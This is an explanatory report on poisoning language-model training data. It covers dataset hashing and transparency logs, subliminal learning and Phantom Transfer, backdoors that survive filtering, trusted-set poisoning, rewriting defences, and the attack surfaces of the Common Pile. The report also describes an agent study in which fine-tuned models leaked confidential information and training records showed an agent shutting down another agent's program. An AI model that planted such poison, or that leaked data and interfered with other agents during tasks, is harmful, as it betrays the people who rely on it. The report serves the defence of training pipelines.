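LAION had to remove items from a dataset that was meant to stay fixed, and other publishers face the same conflict for ordinary legal reasons. The Stack v2, a dataset for training models that write programs, covers about 3.3 billion files from 104 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. BigCode's *the-stack-v2* explains that the dataset lists identifiers instead of containing the code. Users fetch the files with these identifiers from Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive that aims to preserve all publicly available source code.

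The identifiers in this index work differently from web addresses. A *SWHID* (software hash identifier) is computed from the content it refers to, using SHA-1. According to the SWHID website, the scheme became an international standard in April 2025. A buyer who fetches a file can recompute the identifier to check whether it is the right file. Nobody can take over a SWHID as they could a lapsed domain, because it refers to only one particular piece of content.

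The use of SHA-1 drew a complaint in a January 2026 exchange on a programmers' mailing list, *Version 2 of SWHID, ISO/IEC 18670:2025?* (2026). The reply was that SHA-1 is used here to identify files, and that the scheme was not designed to withstand deliberate collisions. SWHID is a little more reassuring, stating that the method of calculation keeps currently known collision attacks from producing valid identifiers, and that the version number in each identifier allows a later move to a stronger hash. That is probably enough for archiving, but a buyer worried about poisoning has to consider deliberate collisions, and would do well to compute SHA-256 hashes of the files after fetching them.

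A permanent identifier doesn't guarantee that the file it refers to will stay available. Programmers can ask BigCode to remove their code from The Stack v2, and everyone who downloads the dataset has to agree to update their copy to the most recent usable version. Version 2.0.1, which BigCode used to train StarCoder2, left out projects whose owners had objected before 20 October 2023. Version 2.1.0 removed projects whose owners had objected before 9 April 2024, along with projects that were no longer public. So a researcher who follows the rules can't keep the exact corpus StarCoder2 was trained on, and neither can an auditor who later wants to check it for poisoned data.

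In practice the removals reach only some of the copies. The Turing Way, a handbook on research methods, reports that people had downloaded the first version of The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023. Updating those copies depends on the goodwill of the people who downloaded them. BigCode planned to issue an update every three months and warned that the schedule might change, but the change log for The Stack v2 lists no removals after April 2024.

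Software Heritage has the same difficulty. Its *Alterations of the Software Architecture Archive* says the archive can be viewed as append-only, meaning that people add to it but don't change what is there, though staff may still have to delete or hide files on request. This is laborious because several internal systems hold copies of the same data, according to Software Heritage's *Document takedown request processing workflow*. Other institutions also run mirrors, which are full copies of the archive, under the laws of their own countries. Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors* says that a deletion from the main archive does not pass to the mirrors automatically, and that each operator must review it.

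The archive sometimes refuses requests to delete or change projects. In a mailing-list post, Biscuolo quotes its reply to one such request, in which the archive answered that other authors had contributed under licences that allow copying, and that its mission includes ensuring the integrity of the code.

For a buyer who fears poison, deletion cuts both ways. It allows a publisher to withdraw a malicious file, but it can also destroy the evidence before anyone has examined it. Hashes soften the conflict, because a publisher can delete a file and keep its hash. The remaining files can still be checked one by one, and the buyer can see that something used to be there. With two versions of the list, anyone can also check that the new version only leaves things out. LAION says that Re-LAION-5B is a true subset of the old dataset with nothing added, which a person with the old index could confirm.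 (LAION has asked everyone to stop using the old index, so fewer and fewer people can.)

### One version for every user

All of this assumes that the publisher is honest. A dishonest publisher could make two lists, a clean one for the public and one for the bank that includes a few hundred poisoned files. The bank's downloads would match the bank's list, and independent reviewers would find nothing wrong with the public version because its files are clean.

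Carlini and colleagues suggest guarding against this by copying Certificate Transparency, a system that protects the certificates websites use to prove who they are. According to *VCT* (2026), certificates have to go into a public append-only log, and outsiders can check that the log includes a given certificate and that nobody has rewritten earlier entries.

Such logs use a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. For four items with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the steps are

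$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \parallel h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \parallel h_4), \qquad r = H(h_{12} \parallel h_{34})$$

where $\parallel$ means writing one hash after the other, and the last hash, $r$, is called the root. To prove that the third item is in the log, the operator sends the buyer only $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The buyer hashes the item to get $h_3$, computes $h_{34}$ and then $r$, and compares the result with the published root. Doubling the number of items adds only one hash to the proof. For the 5.5 billion entries of Re-LAION-5B, the buyer would need 33 hashes, or about one kilobyte, whereas the full list of SHA-256 hashes takes up 177 gigabytes.

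A second kind of proof shows that a newer root covers all the old entries in the same order, with new ones added only at the end. The operator signs every root. If the publisher must log each version of the dataset, and the bank accepts only logged versions, then the bank's poisoned version is in the public log, where reviewers can see that it exists and ask for it.

The publisher could try to get round this by running two logs, one for the bank and one for everybody else. The bank and an outsider can detect this, but only if they compare their signed roots, which belong to histories that can't both be true. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a similar log for software tools used by language models, and its guarantee holds only if people preserve the roots and export them from the system. A log gives the buyer very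 little assurance if its roots stay with its operator.

*Atlas* (2025) describes such a log for AI development. Programs at each stage record what goes into a dataset or model and how it changes, sign the record and submit it to an append-only Merkle tree, where a buyer's verifier can look it up. If the log holds only hashes, the publisher can still delete a file and add an entry recording the deletion. This doesn't work for very short items such as telephone numbers, because anyone can recover a number from its hash by trying all the possible numbers.

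A log can't stop a publisher from giving everyone the same poisoned data, but it does prevent the publisher from poisoning only the bank's copy. Reviewers therefore have the same files as the bank and some chance of finding the poison.

### Content hashes in 2026

The most widely used image datasets now have some kind of content hash, though there are gaps. Except for Re-LAION-5B, the index entries in the table come from Carlini and colleagues, whose information dates from 2023 and 2024, so some publishers may have added hashes since.

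| Dataset | What the buyer gets | Hash of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B | Index | MD5, computed in early 2023 |
| CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M | Index | SHA-256 |
| PubFig, FaceScrub | Index | Yes, but most download scripts ignore it |
| COYO-700M | Index | Perceptual hash only |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC | Index | None |
| The Stack v2 | Identifiers of archived files | SHA-1, as part of the identifier |
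| The Stack v3 | Snapshot | SHA-1 for each file |
| New Wikipedia exports | Snapshot | SHA-256 |

The Stack v3, released in 2026, provides the files themselves instead of identifiers. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes a full corpus of more than 110 terabytes from 224 million projects, with each file stored under its SHA-1 hash. The hashes are less useful in the smaller version prepared for training. In the steps Hugging Face lists, one program computes the hash, and a later one replaces names, passwords and e-mail addresses with placeholders. The hash of a file altered this way would match only the original text, which the buyer of the training version doesn't have. The buyer could check the unaltered file in the full corpus and then repeat the replacement, but few people will go to that trouble.

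Many publishers also get hashes automatically. Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of public datasets, records large files in its ordinary repositories by their SHA-256 hash, and the change history of one code dataset there lists the old and new hash of each altered file. These hashes fix the corpus if the files contain the text itself, but if the files contain only web addresses, the hashes fix only the addresses and the images can still change, as with LAION's first hashes.

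Neither LAION's announcement nor the descriptions of The Stack v2 and v3 mention a public log like the one Carlini and colleagues proposed, so users of these datasets still rely on the publisher to give everyone the same version. The bank doesn't need the publisher's hashes if it has room to store the corpus. It downloads everything once, has the vetter check that copy, and hashes each file when the vetter finishes with it. The vetter then signs a hash of the list of file hashes, and the training program rejects any file whose hash isn't on the list.

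## Fine-tuning data that passes vetting and is still poisoned

A hash can guarantee that the bank trains on exactly the files its vetter approved, but this helps little if the vetter can't recognise poison. Nobody can read more than a small sample of a pretraining corpus, whereas a fine-tuning set is small enough to read in full. Alpaca, a public dataset for teaching models to follow instructions, has 52,000 prompts with answers. One person reading 250 words a minute could read it in about 100 hours, assuming 30 words per pair.

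That reader will see any poisoned examples, but the examples may not look wrong. In *Phantom Transfer*, a team from the research programme LASR Labs poisoned the Alpaca dataset and then tried 11 ways of cleaning it. None stopped the attack consistently, even when the team gave the filter an exact description of how the attack worked.

### Owls in lists of numbers

The attack builds on *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They made a language model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. Then they removed anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest. That copy came to prefer owls too. Researchers have also transferred misaligned behaviour this way, according to *Subliminal Steering* (2026).

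Researchers call the model that writes the data the teacher and the model trained on it the student. The effect seemed to depend on both having the same starting weights, and Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. In simplified form, let $\Delta$ be the small change to the weights that made the teacher like owls. For an input $x$, this change shifts the teacher's output by about $J_x \Delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how strongly each weight affects the output. The student then takes a training step that brings its own output closer to the teacher's. If training measures the gap between the two by squared error, the step is

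$$\delta = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J_x \Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever $x$ is about. If the student starts from different weights, its matrix differs from the teacher's, and the overlap can be negative.

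This condition was good news for buyers, because a model that starts from fresh random weights doesn't share them with any teacher. When researchers trained the Chinese model Qwen on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared. Shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data also destroyed the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

The condition is less strict than it looked, because the effect can also cross between different models, though usually only weakly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with many pairs of small models. They counted the students that gave the animal's name a higher probability than any student of an unbiased teacher did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35 percentage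 points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% passed, and the median gain was under one point, though one student gained 61. The strongest transfers between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language.

Tang and colleagues also found where part of the signal is. They replaced every number in the lists with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number to start a list. The new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. Reading such lists one at a time can't reveal the signal, because it lies in how often ordinary numbers occur across the whole set.

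### Short answers from a biased teacher

*Phantom Transfer* extended the effect from numbers to ordinary prose. Its teacher was either OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. The teacher was told to love one of four subjects (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to answer Alpaca's prompts briefly.

Then they cleaned the answers much as a careful vetter would. They discarded every pair that matched any of about 100 patterns for the subject, such as "Parliament" or "sterling" for the UK. They also had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-mini, rate each pair three times for any hint of affection for the subject, and kept only the pairs in which it never found one.

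What remains looks like a dataset for teaching brevity. For example, the UK-loving teacher's answer to a prompt for 15 degrees Celsius in Fahrenheit is "59°", and its answer to a prompt for the meaning of API is "A software intermediary."

The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B on the full datasets. They then asked each model in 50 different ways to name its favourite thing of some kind and counted how often it named the chosen subject. Comparison models, trained on answers the same teacher wrote without being told to love anything, almost never named it. The poisoned data raised the rate in nearly every combination of teacher, student and subject. GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because it wouldn't adopt the role. In three further models the rate ranged from 6% to 96%.

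The team's best guess is that models learn during pretraining which wordings and framings go with a subject. A teacher model with a pro-UK bias would then leave faint traces of it in its choice of words, and a student model from another company could learn the bias from them because it has learned the same associations. Some of the answers that the later filters caught illustrate how this could happen. One, a list of things people forget for a party, includes "bin liners" where an American would write "trash bags".

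Answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, also carried the preference much better than answers to narrower ones. When trained on 5,000 answers to the most open-ended prompts, the student named the subject more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for answers to moderately open-ended prompts. This fits the guess, since a teacher has more choice of words when writing a story than when converting temperatures.

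But nobody has identified the features that carry the preference, and one of the team's results is hard to explain. They made another, unfiltered dataset by pushing the teacher's internal activity towards the subject instead of instructing the teacher. The answers openly expressed the sentiment, yet they passed on less of it than the filtered answers did. Open praise may therefore be the wrong thing for a vetter to look for.

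### Telling the filter exactly what to look for

The team tested two kinds of defender. A *basic* defender suspects that somebody may have poisoned the data but doesn't know the subject or the method. An *oracle* defender knows both, which no real buyer would.

Each defender had two filters. One removed pairs containing words that were unusually common compared with a reference dataset. The basic defender used the original Alpaca as the reference, while the oracle defender used a clean dataset from the same teacher. The other filter was a judge, again GPT-5.1-mini. For the basic defender, the judge searched 1,000 pairs for suspicious themes and then removed every pair that matched one. For the oracle defender, the judge received a full description of the attack, including the subject, the teacher and examples.

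Both basic filters work against cruder attacks. They caught all the poisoned examples in a dataset with a conventional backdoor, whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". The oracle judge also caught everything in a dataset meant to give a model Hitler's persona.

On the *Phantom Transfer* data from Gemma, the basic judge caught between 0.1% and 1.2% of the poisoned examples, and the oracle judge between 1.4% and 5.8%. The word filters caught 4% to 5%, partly by flagging harmless features such as code formatting. The basic filter and basic judge also flagged clean data. On a clean dataset, the filter flagged 3.6% of pairs and the judge flagged 7.8%, a larger share than it flagged in the poisoned data.

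The next table shows how often the fine-tuned models named the chosen subject after each defence. The first row is the baseline, for which the team removed 10% of the pairs at random. The single-subject columns show results for GPT-4.1, and the last column shows the average across the four subjects for GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | GPT-4.1 Mini, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
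| Random removal | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| Word filter, basic | 74% | 86% | 10% | 54% | 63% |
| Word filter, oracle | 80% | 88% | 20% | 52% | 61% |
| Judge, basic | 74% | 74% | 31% | 58% | 54% |
| Judge, oracle | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% | 50% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% | 33% |

Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so a ten-point difference between single cells means little. The filters made no clear difference, and the oracle judge helped slightly at most. Paraphrasing did more, lowering the average across both models and all four subjects from 58% to 36%. The paper calls the reductions from paraphrasing and the oracle judge marginal, which seems to understate the effect of paraphrasing. Still, the bank could not call a model clean if it names Reagan 60% of the time.

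Five more defences, tested on GPT-4.1 Mini, did no better on the whole. Four convert each pair into numbers and look for unusual clusters or outliers, and none stopped the attack. For the fifth, the team trained a small model on actual poisoned examples for the same four subjects. That model picked the right class out of five only about 30% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Filtering with it eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the preferences for the other three subjects at 34%, 56% and 36%.

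### From a preference to a backdoor

When the team asked direct questions of models trained on the standard pro-Reagan poison, a judge said something was off in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model.

The team also built a version with a trigger. In half of a 50,000-pair dataset, the prompts hinted at Reagan and the answers hinted at Catholicism through wording alone, since filters had removed open references to either. Models trained on this dataset named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned jazz or robotics. The backdoor survived the oracle judge and paraphrasing. Direct questioning worked much less well on these models.

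Some limits of the work favour the buyer. The planted behaviour is a harmless preference, and nobody has used this method to make a model approve loans or write insecure code. All the datasets teach brief answers, so the attack may not hide as well in longer ones. The team also didn't formally test whether human readers could spot the poisoned examples, and said only that the examples looked harmless to them. Someone with 100 hours might still notice something the judges missed.

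The attack depends on the percentage of examples that are poisoned, which was 100% in the main experiments. A supplier who sells the bank a complete fine-tuning set can poison every example, and so can whoever controls the model that wrote the answers, but a stranger who adds a few examples to a shared dataset can't.

Other attacks need fewer examples and can still be hard to filter out. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and tried ten filtering setups. Five found none of the poisoned examples. The most accurate caught 38.8% of them, but nearly two-thirds of what it flagged was harmless. A language model acting as judge caught 4.1%.

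### A trusted sample with one bad picture in it

Many defences start from a small set of examples known to be clean and use it to detect poisoned data, test a finished model or train a backdoor away, so nobody has to find the poison by reading. This requirement seems modest, since a vetter who can't clean a whole dataset might still be able to pick out a few hundred good examples.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested what happens if the vetter makes a mistake. They added a few poisoned images to the trusted set used by five well-known defences for image classifiers.

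| Defence and measure | Size of trusted set | Result with a clean set | Bad pictures in the set | Result with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: poisoned pictures caught | 100 | 99.95% | 1 | 3.1% |
| MNTD: score for spotting backdoored models (guessing gives 50%) | 1,000 | 99.9% | 10 | 62.8% |
| I-BAU: how often the trigger still works | 1,000 | 12.6% | 8 | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse: how often the trigger still works | 1,000 | 18.8% | 30 | 62.7% |
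| MW-Net: accuracy after training on partly mislabelled data | 100 | 91.2% | 20 | 81.8% |

One poisoned image in a hundred was enough to make the frequency detector useless. MW-Net was the most robust, losing about nine percentage points of accuracy when a fifth of its trusted set was mislabelled.

The researchers then asked whether people could pick a clean enough set. They recruited 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies and prepared 16 datasets of 1,000 small photographs, each poisoned at a rate of 10% with a different attack. Three people inspected each dataset and marked every picture as clean or not. The inspectors wrongly flagged 9% of the clean pictures.

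The inspectors' success depended on what the attacker had changed. When only the label was wrong, such as a picture of a frog labeled as a ship, they caught 92% of the poisoned pictures. When both the picture and its label had been changed, they caught 89%. But when the attack altered the picture slightly and left the correct label in place, they missed more than 86%. A tenth of each dataset was poisoned, so someone who flagged a tenth of the pictures at random would have missed about 90% of the poisoned ones.

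Suppose such pictures make up 1% of a dataset and people inspect 1,000 of its items for the trusted set. About ten will be poisoned, and the inspectors will let eight or nine of them through. Eight bad pictures were enough to undo I-BAU, although Zeng and colleagues measured that with a different attack. They used only one collection of very small photographs, and people might do better with larger ones. These results don't show how well people would do with text, but an answer such as "59°", like a correctly labelled picture, contains no mistake for a reader to catch.

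Existing automatic methods did no better overall. The researchers used five of them to select the 100 pictures from the attacked class that looked most normal. The cleanest selection was 94% clean, below the purity the defences need. Several methods did worse than random choice, and one selected only poisoned pictures when tested against an attack that leaves labels correct.

They also propose a remedy. A model trained on clean pictures should do badly on poisoned ones, so their program looks for the part $B$ of the dataset $D$ that makes the rest hardest to predict:

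$$B^{*} = \arg\max_{B} \sum_{z \in D \setminus B} L\left(\theta^{*}(B), z\right)$$

Here $\theta^{*}(B)$ are the weights of a model trained on $B$ alone, and $L$ measures its error on a picture $z$ from outside $B$. Nobody can try every possible $B$, so the program gives each picture a weight and adjusts it gradually. The program selected a set with no poisoned pictures under a wide range of attacks.

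This filter is useful for images, but it assumes that clean examples outnumber poisoned ones and that the two differ enough for a model to distinguish them. Neither assumption looks safe for the data in *Phantom Transfer*. If one biased teacher wrote every answer, the dataset has no clean part to select.

### Who checks the checkers

Models do much of the vetting. *Phantom Transfer* used one to judge and paraphrase examples, and web-scale pipelines use small classifiers to score pages. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how curators select image data by the billion. LAION kept image-caption pairs that CLIP scored as good matches. DINOv2, another image model, was trained on 142 million images. Its developers collected them by using an existing model to search 1.2 billion web images for ones that resembled a trusted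 collection.

If somebody has poisoned the selecting model, it may favour the attacker's material or leave it in. This is a realistic worry for CLIP, since Carlini and colleagues needed to replace only 1,000 images to change how such a model treats a chosen picture. Gupta and Passerone propose a detector that checks the curators' output for poison. It performed well on three kinds of attack, but it is built on ImageBind, a ready-made model whose training data the bank would also have to vet, probably with a model's help.

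A model that writes training text has more influence than one that only keeps or discards it. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of an AI agent at work, some with harmful steps such as shutting down another agent's program. After fine-tuning on them, the open model Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information in 24.9% of test runs, up from 4.6%. Gemini then removed every harmful step from the records, but a model trained on the cleaned version still leaked in 24.6% of runs.

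When Gemini wrote harmless records from the start, the leaking rate was 15.5%, and when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote records for the same tasks, it was 11.0%. No attacker was involved, so the choice of writer alone seems to matter. Dixit tested only one student model, using a single prompt many times, so the gap between the two writers could be particular to that set-up. The set-up is a less likely explanation for the near-identical results before and after cleaning. Whatever raised the leaking rate was spread through the records rather than contained in the steps that a vetter would remove.

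Models can still be useful vetters despite the regress. To get poison past a judge by corrupting it, an attacker has to tamper with that particular model in a way that matches the poison. The bank can make this much harder by using judges from several unrelated makers and discarding whatever any of them flags. It can't spread its trust so easily when a model writes the dataset, because a bias in that model can affect every sentence. But even uncorrupted judges don't help if they can't detect the poison, which was presumably the problem with the oracle judge in *Phantom Transfer*.

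### Rewriting with clean examples at hand

A vetter who can't recognise poisoned examples can still try to remove the poison by rewriting every example. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) improves on plain paraphrasing by giving the rewriting model good text to imitate. For each training example, a search program finds the most similar examples in a collection assumed to be harmless. The model receives these with the original and writes a new version, and the developer trains only on the new versions.

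They tested five backdoors that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests, on four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The table gives the average success rate of the attacks.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without examples | 40.2% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% |
| CleanGen, which screens the trained model's output | 49.0% |
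| CROW, which changes the training method | 68.6% |

The harmless examples account for about ten points of the improvement, and rewriting accounts for the rest. In one timed case, rewriting, training and testing took 6.5 minutes in total instead of 4.7, while CleanGen took 34. The method also reduced the effect of harmful training data that had no trigger by 55% on average.

Halloran and Bhatt prove that the rewriter is more likely to produce harmless text with the examples than without them, but the proof doesn't guarantee a safe result in either case. After rewriting, the attack's success rate ranged from 16.5% to 44.6% depending on the model, and the bank couldn't accept even the lower rate for a loan program.

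The method also needs a trusted dataset and a trusted model, both of which were in doubt above. The collection of harmless examples is another trusted dataset. The experiments used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with answers written by language models. The model that does the rewriting was a free one that a third party had modified to stop it refusing requests, though a bank would presumably choose a different one.

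These tests covered attacks with openly harmful content, which gives a rewriter something to remove. The paper doesn't test *Phantom Transfer*, where more than half of the effect survived plain paraphrasing. In the test by Graf and colleagues, most of the planted product claims survived rewriting, and whatever carries the preference in *Phantom Transfer* may survive it too. Giving the rewriter better examples to imitate might change that, but it would need testing.

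### Averaging over the whole dataset

If the poison is a slight slant spread over thousands of answers, it should be easier to see in their average than in any one of them. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, tested this on datasets of the *Phantom Transfer* kind. They used a small language model that turns a text $a$ into a row of numbers $\phi(a)$ representing its meaning. For a dataset $D$ of prompts $q$ with answers $a$, they computed

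$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(q,a) \in D} \left(\phi(a) - \bar{\phi}(q)\right)$$

where $\bar{\phi}(q)$ is the average for answers that clean models give to the same prompt. What all the models have in common cancels out, and the slant remains. They then looked for the 20 terms in a large vocabulary whose numbers lie closest to the result.

With a clean copy of the teacher for comparison, the list included a term related to the hidden subject for 97% of the datasets, and a term related to a given wrong subject in 7% of cases. A buyer would rarely know which model was the teacher. With other models for comparison, the figures were 57% and 11%. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores were 0.83 with the clean teacher and 0.46 with the other models.

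In one version of the method, the terms closest to GPT-4.1's pro-UK dataset included "telly", "bloke" and "chap". For Gemma's pro-UK dataset, they included "antiques", "vintage" and "pub". The method often identifies the general area but not the exact subject, as when it confused Reagan with Stalin. It also can't distinguish a bias towards a subject from a bias against it.

This is the most promising check so far for this kind of poison, because it needs no list of suspects and evaluates the dataset as a whole. However, Jürß and Liò tested only fully poisoned datasets with one bias each. If a tenth of the answers are poisoned, their contribution to the average shrinks to a tenth. The attack also weakens as the poisoned share falls, so the attack and the check might weaken together, but nobody has measured which stops working first.

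The check also can't clean a dataset, because it doesn't identify particular examples. A bank that gets a suspicious result can reject the whole dataset or, if it trusts the prompts, keep them and have people or another model write new answers. Paying people to do this is expensive, and if the bank uses another model, it has to consider where that model's behavior came from.

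## The Common Pile and other corpora limited to known sources

If vetters can't recognise poisoned text, the bank can try to keep out the people who might plant it. A developer starts with nothing and admits only sources it can name, instead of filtering a whole crawl. The best-documented attempt had a legal purpose. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model can do well without unlicensed copyrighted text. They collected 693 million documents, or 7.6 terabytes of mostly English text, from 30 sources. Filtering and removing duplicates left 234 million documents, or 1.8 terabytes, to train on. Thirteen institutions spent two years on the work, according to EleutherAI's announcement of the release, also titled *The Common Pile v0.1*.

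### Who vouches for the licence

Kandpal and colleagues admitted text to the Common Pile only if it was in the public domain or had a licence that lets anybody use, change and share it for any purpose. Their main worry was *licence laundering*, in which somebody reposts another person's work under a free licence. They therefore used only sources where they were confident the copyright holder had chosen the licence, and rejected some popular collections, such as the research catalogue OpenAlex.

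The Common Pile's licence checks varied by source. For web pages, a program searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages that mention an open licence. On some of these pages the licence covered only a photograph, so people reviewed the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept 537. People also picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels. For code, the Common Pile relied on the automatic licence detection in The Stack v2.

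The table lists the main groups of sources, with their shares of the training tokens.

| Source | Share | Basis for the licence | Who can add text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 34% | Licence recorded for each paper or journal | Authors of papers |
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 13% | The sites' terms | Anyone |
| Program code | 13% | Automatic detection | Anyone with a public project |
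| Web pages | 9% | Automatic search, then a check of each domain by hand | Website owners, perhaps commenters |
| Wikipedia and its sister projects | 9% | The sites' terms | Anyone |
| Patents, court decisions and government records | 9% | Mostly the legal status of official documents | Officials, courts, patent applicants |
| Discussions on GitHub | 6% | Licence of the project under discussion | Anyone |
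| Old books | 2% | Mostly the date of publication | Authors who are mostly dead |

Different parties vouch for different rows of the data, and only for the right to use the text. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that the Common Pile probably still contains some wrongly licensed text.

### What the Comma models can do

To test the corpus, Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They compared each with models of the same size that other developers had trained on as many tokens of unlicensed text. In the table, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can predict how an everyday scene is likely to continue, and HumanEval tests whether it can write short programs. The table also includes Qwen3 8B to show how a 2025 model with a far larger training budget scores.

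| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 34.8% | 76.2% | 19.9% | 53.4% |
| StableLM | 1 trillion | 45.2% | 75.6% | 23.1% | 54.0% |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 40.3% | 72.6% | 27.6% | 54.5% |
| Comma | 1 trillion | 42.4% | 62.6% | 36.5% | 54.7% |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 45.8% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 48.5% | 74.1% | 43.1% | 58.8% |
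| Comma | 2 trillion | 49.8% | 64.4% | 44.2% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0% | 77.0% | 94.5% | 71.3% |

On average, the version of Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens beats Llama 2 but not DeepSeekLLM. The 1-trillion-token version narrowly beats all the older models with the same training budget, but its lead comes from programming. Without the two programming tests, it averages 58.9% and LLaMA averages 59.9%. On HellaSwag, it scores about 8 to 15 points below the models with the same training budget. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models do better on this test when their training data includes personal blogs and text about hobbies and sports. The Common Pile has little such text.

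The Common Pile v0.1 also compares datasets by training identical models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on FineWeb, a filtered web crawl, averaged 43.7% on seven tests, compared with 40.8% for Comma's data and 37.6% for Common Corpus, an earlier openly licensed collection. By this measure, restricting the sources lowers the average score by about three points.

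The amount of text may be a more serious limit. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat many of their sources six times to reach 1 trillion tokens, and roughly twice as many times to reach 2 trillion. A developer who wants to train on 36 trillion tokens, the number used for Qwen3, can't get them from this corpus.

The later *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) also ranks Comma's data above Common Corpus but below the best datasets without a licence rule. MixtureVitae, another permissively licensed collection, came close to the filtered crawl FineWeb-Edu on the average of 11 tests, but almost entirely because of two tests where instruction-like training text helps. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led by 64% to 59%.

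Other developers have extended the approach to other languages. *The German Commons* (2025) describes 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. *Dynaword* (2025) proposes openly licensed datasets that their maintainers keep improving. It criticises earlier datasets for their poor scans and their makers for not publishing how they processed the text, which makes the datasets hard for outsiders to validate.

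### Lawful, good and free of malice

Calling a corpus "curated" can mean that it is lawful to use, that it is good training material, or that nobody has planted anything in it. Text can meet one of these standards and fail another. Patents are lawful but make poor training material, so Kandpal and colleagues used only a quarter of theirs. Most of FineWeb is good training material but has no open licence. A clear and helpful forum answer can have an open licence and still be poisoned.

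Even a perfect licence check would pass planted text, because the attacker wrote it and so holds the copyright. By posting an answer on Stack Exchange, the attacker grants the permission that the check requires.

About 30% of Comma's training tokens come from places where anyone can post, namely Stack Exchange, wikis, GitHub discussions, a chat service for users of the Ubuntu operating system, and the recipe site Foodista. Including program code raises the share to about 43%. In the last phase of training, for which Kandpal and colleagues chose high-quality sources, the share was 47%.

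Some of their choices also help an attacker. They append readers' comments to Foodista's articles and include the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss changes. They took the GitHub discussions from an archive that keeps each comment as first posted. If someone later edits a malicious passage out of a comment, the corpus still has the original, so the attacker doesn't need the careful timing that a Wikipedia edit requires. The filter that removes documents full of unlikely words runs on scanned books and patents, but not on any of these public sources.

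Repetition may help the attacker too. Training goes through Stack Exchange, GitHub discussions and Wikipedia six times. If a model learned as much from six passes over one document as from six different documents, about 42 posts could have the same effect as 250. The attacker would probably need more than 42, since models tend to learn less from each repetition.

The bank could drop every source that accepts contributions from the public and still keep more than half of the training mix, including the research papers, court decisions and old books. Kandpal and colleagues didn't train a model on such a selection. It would contain hardly any program code and no Stack Exchange, so a model trained on it would probably lack most of Comma's advantage in programming.

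### Text from before 1931

Choosing text by date can also exclude attackers, because nobody writing in 1925 was trying to influence a language model. The Common Pile mostly lacks this protection, since about half of it dates from 2020 or later.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a twin on FineWeb, with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than its twin on average, but the gap roughly halved when they removed questions about things unknown in 1930. The two did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

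They suspect that scanning errors explain part of the remaining gap. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

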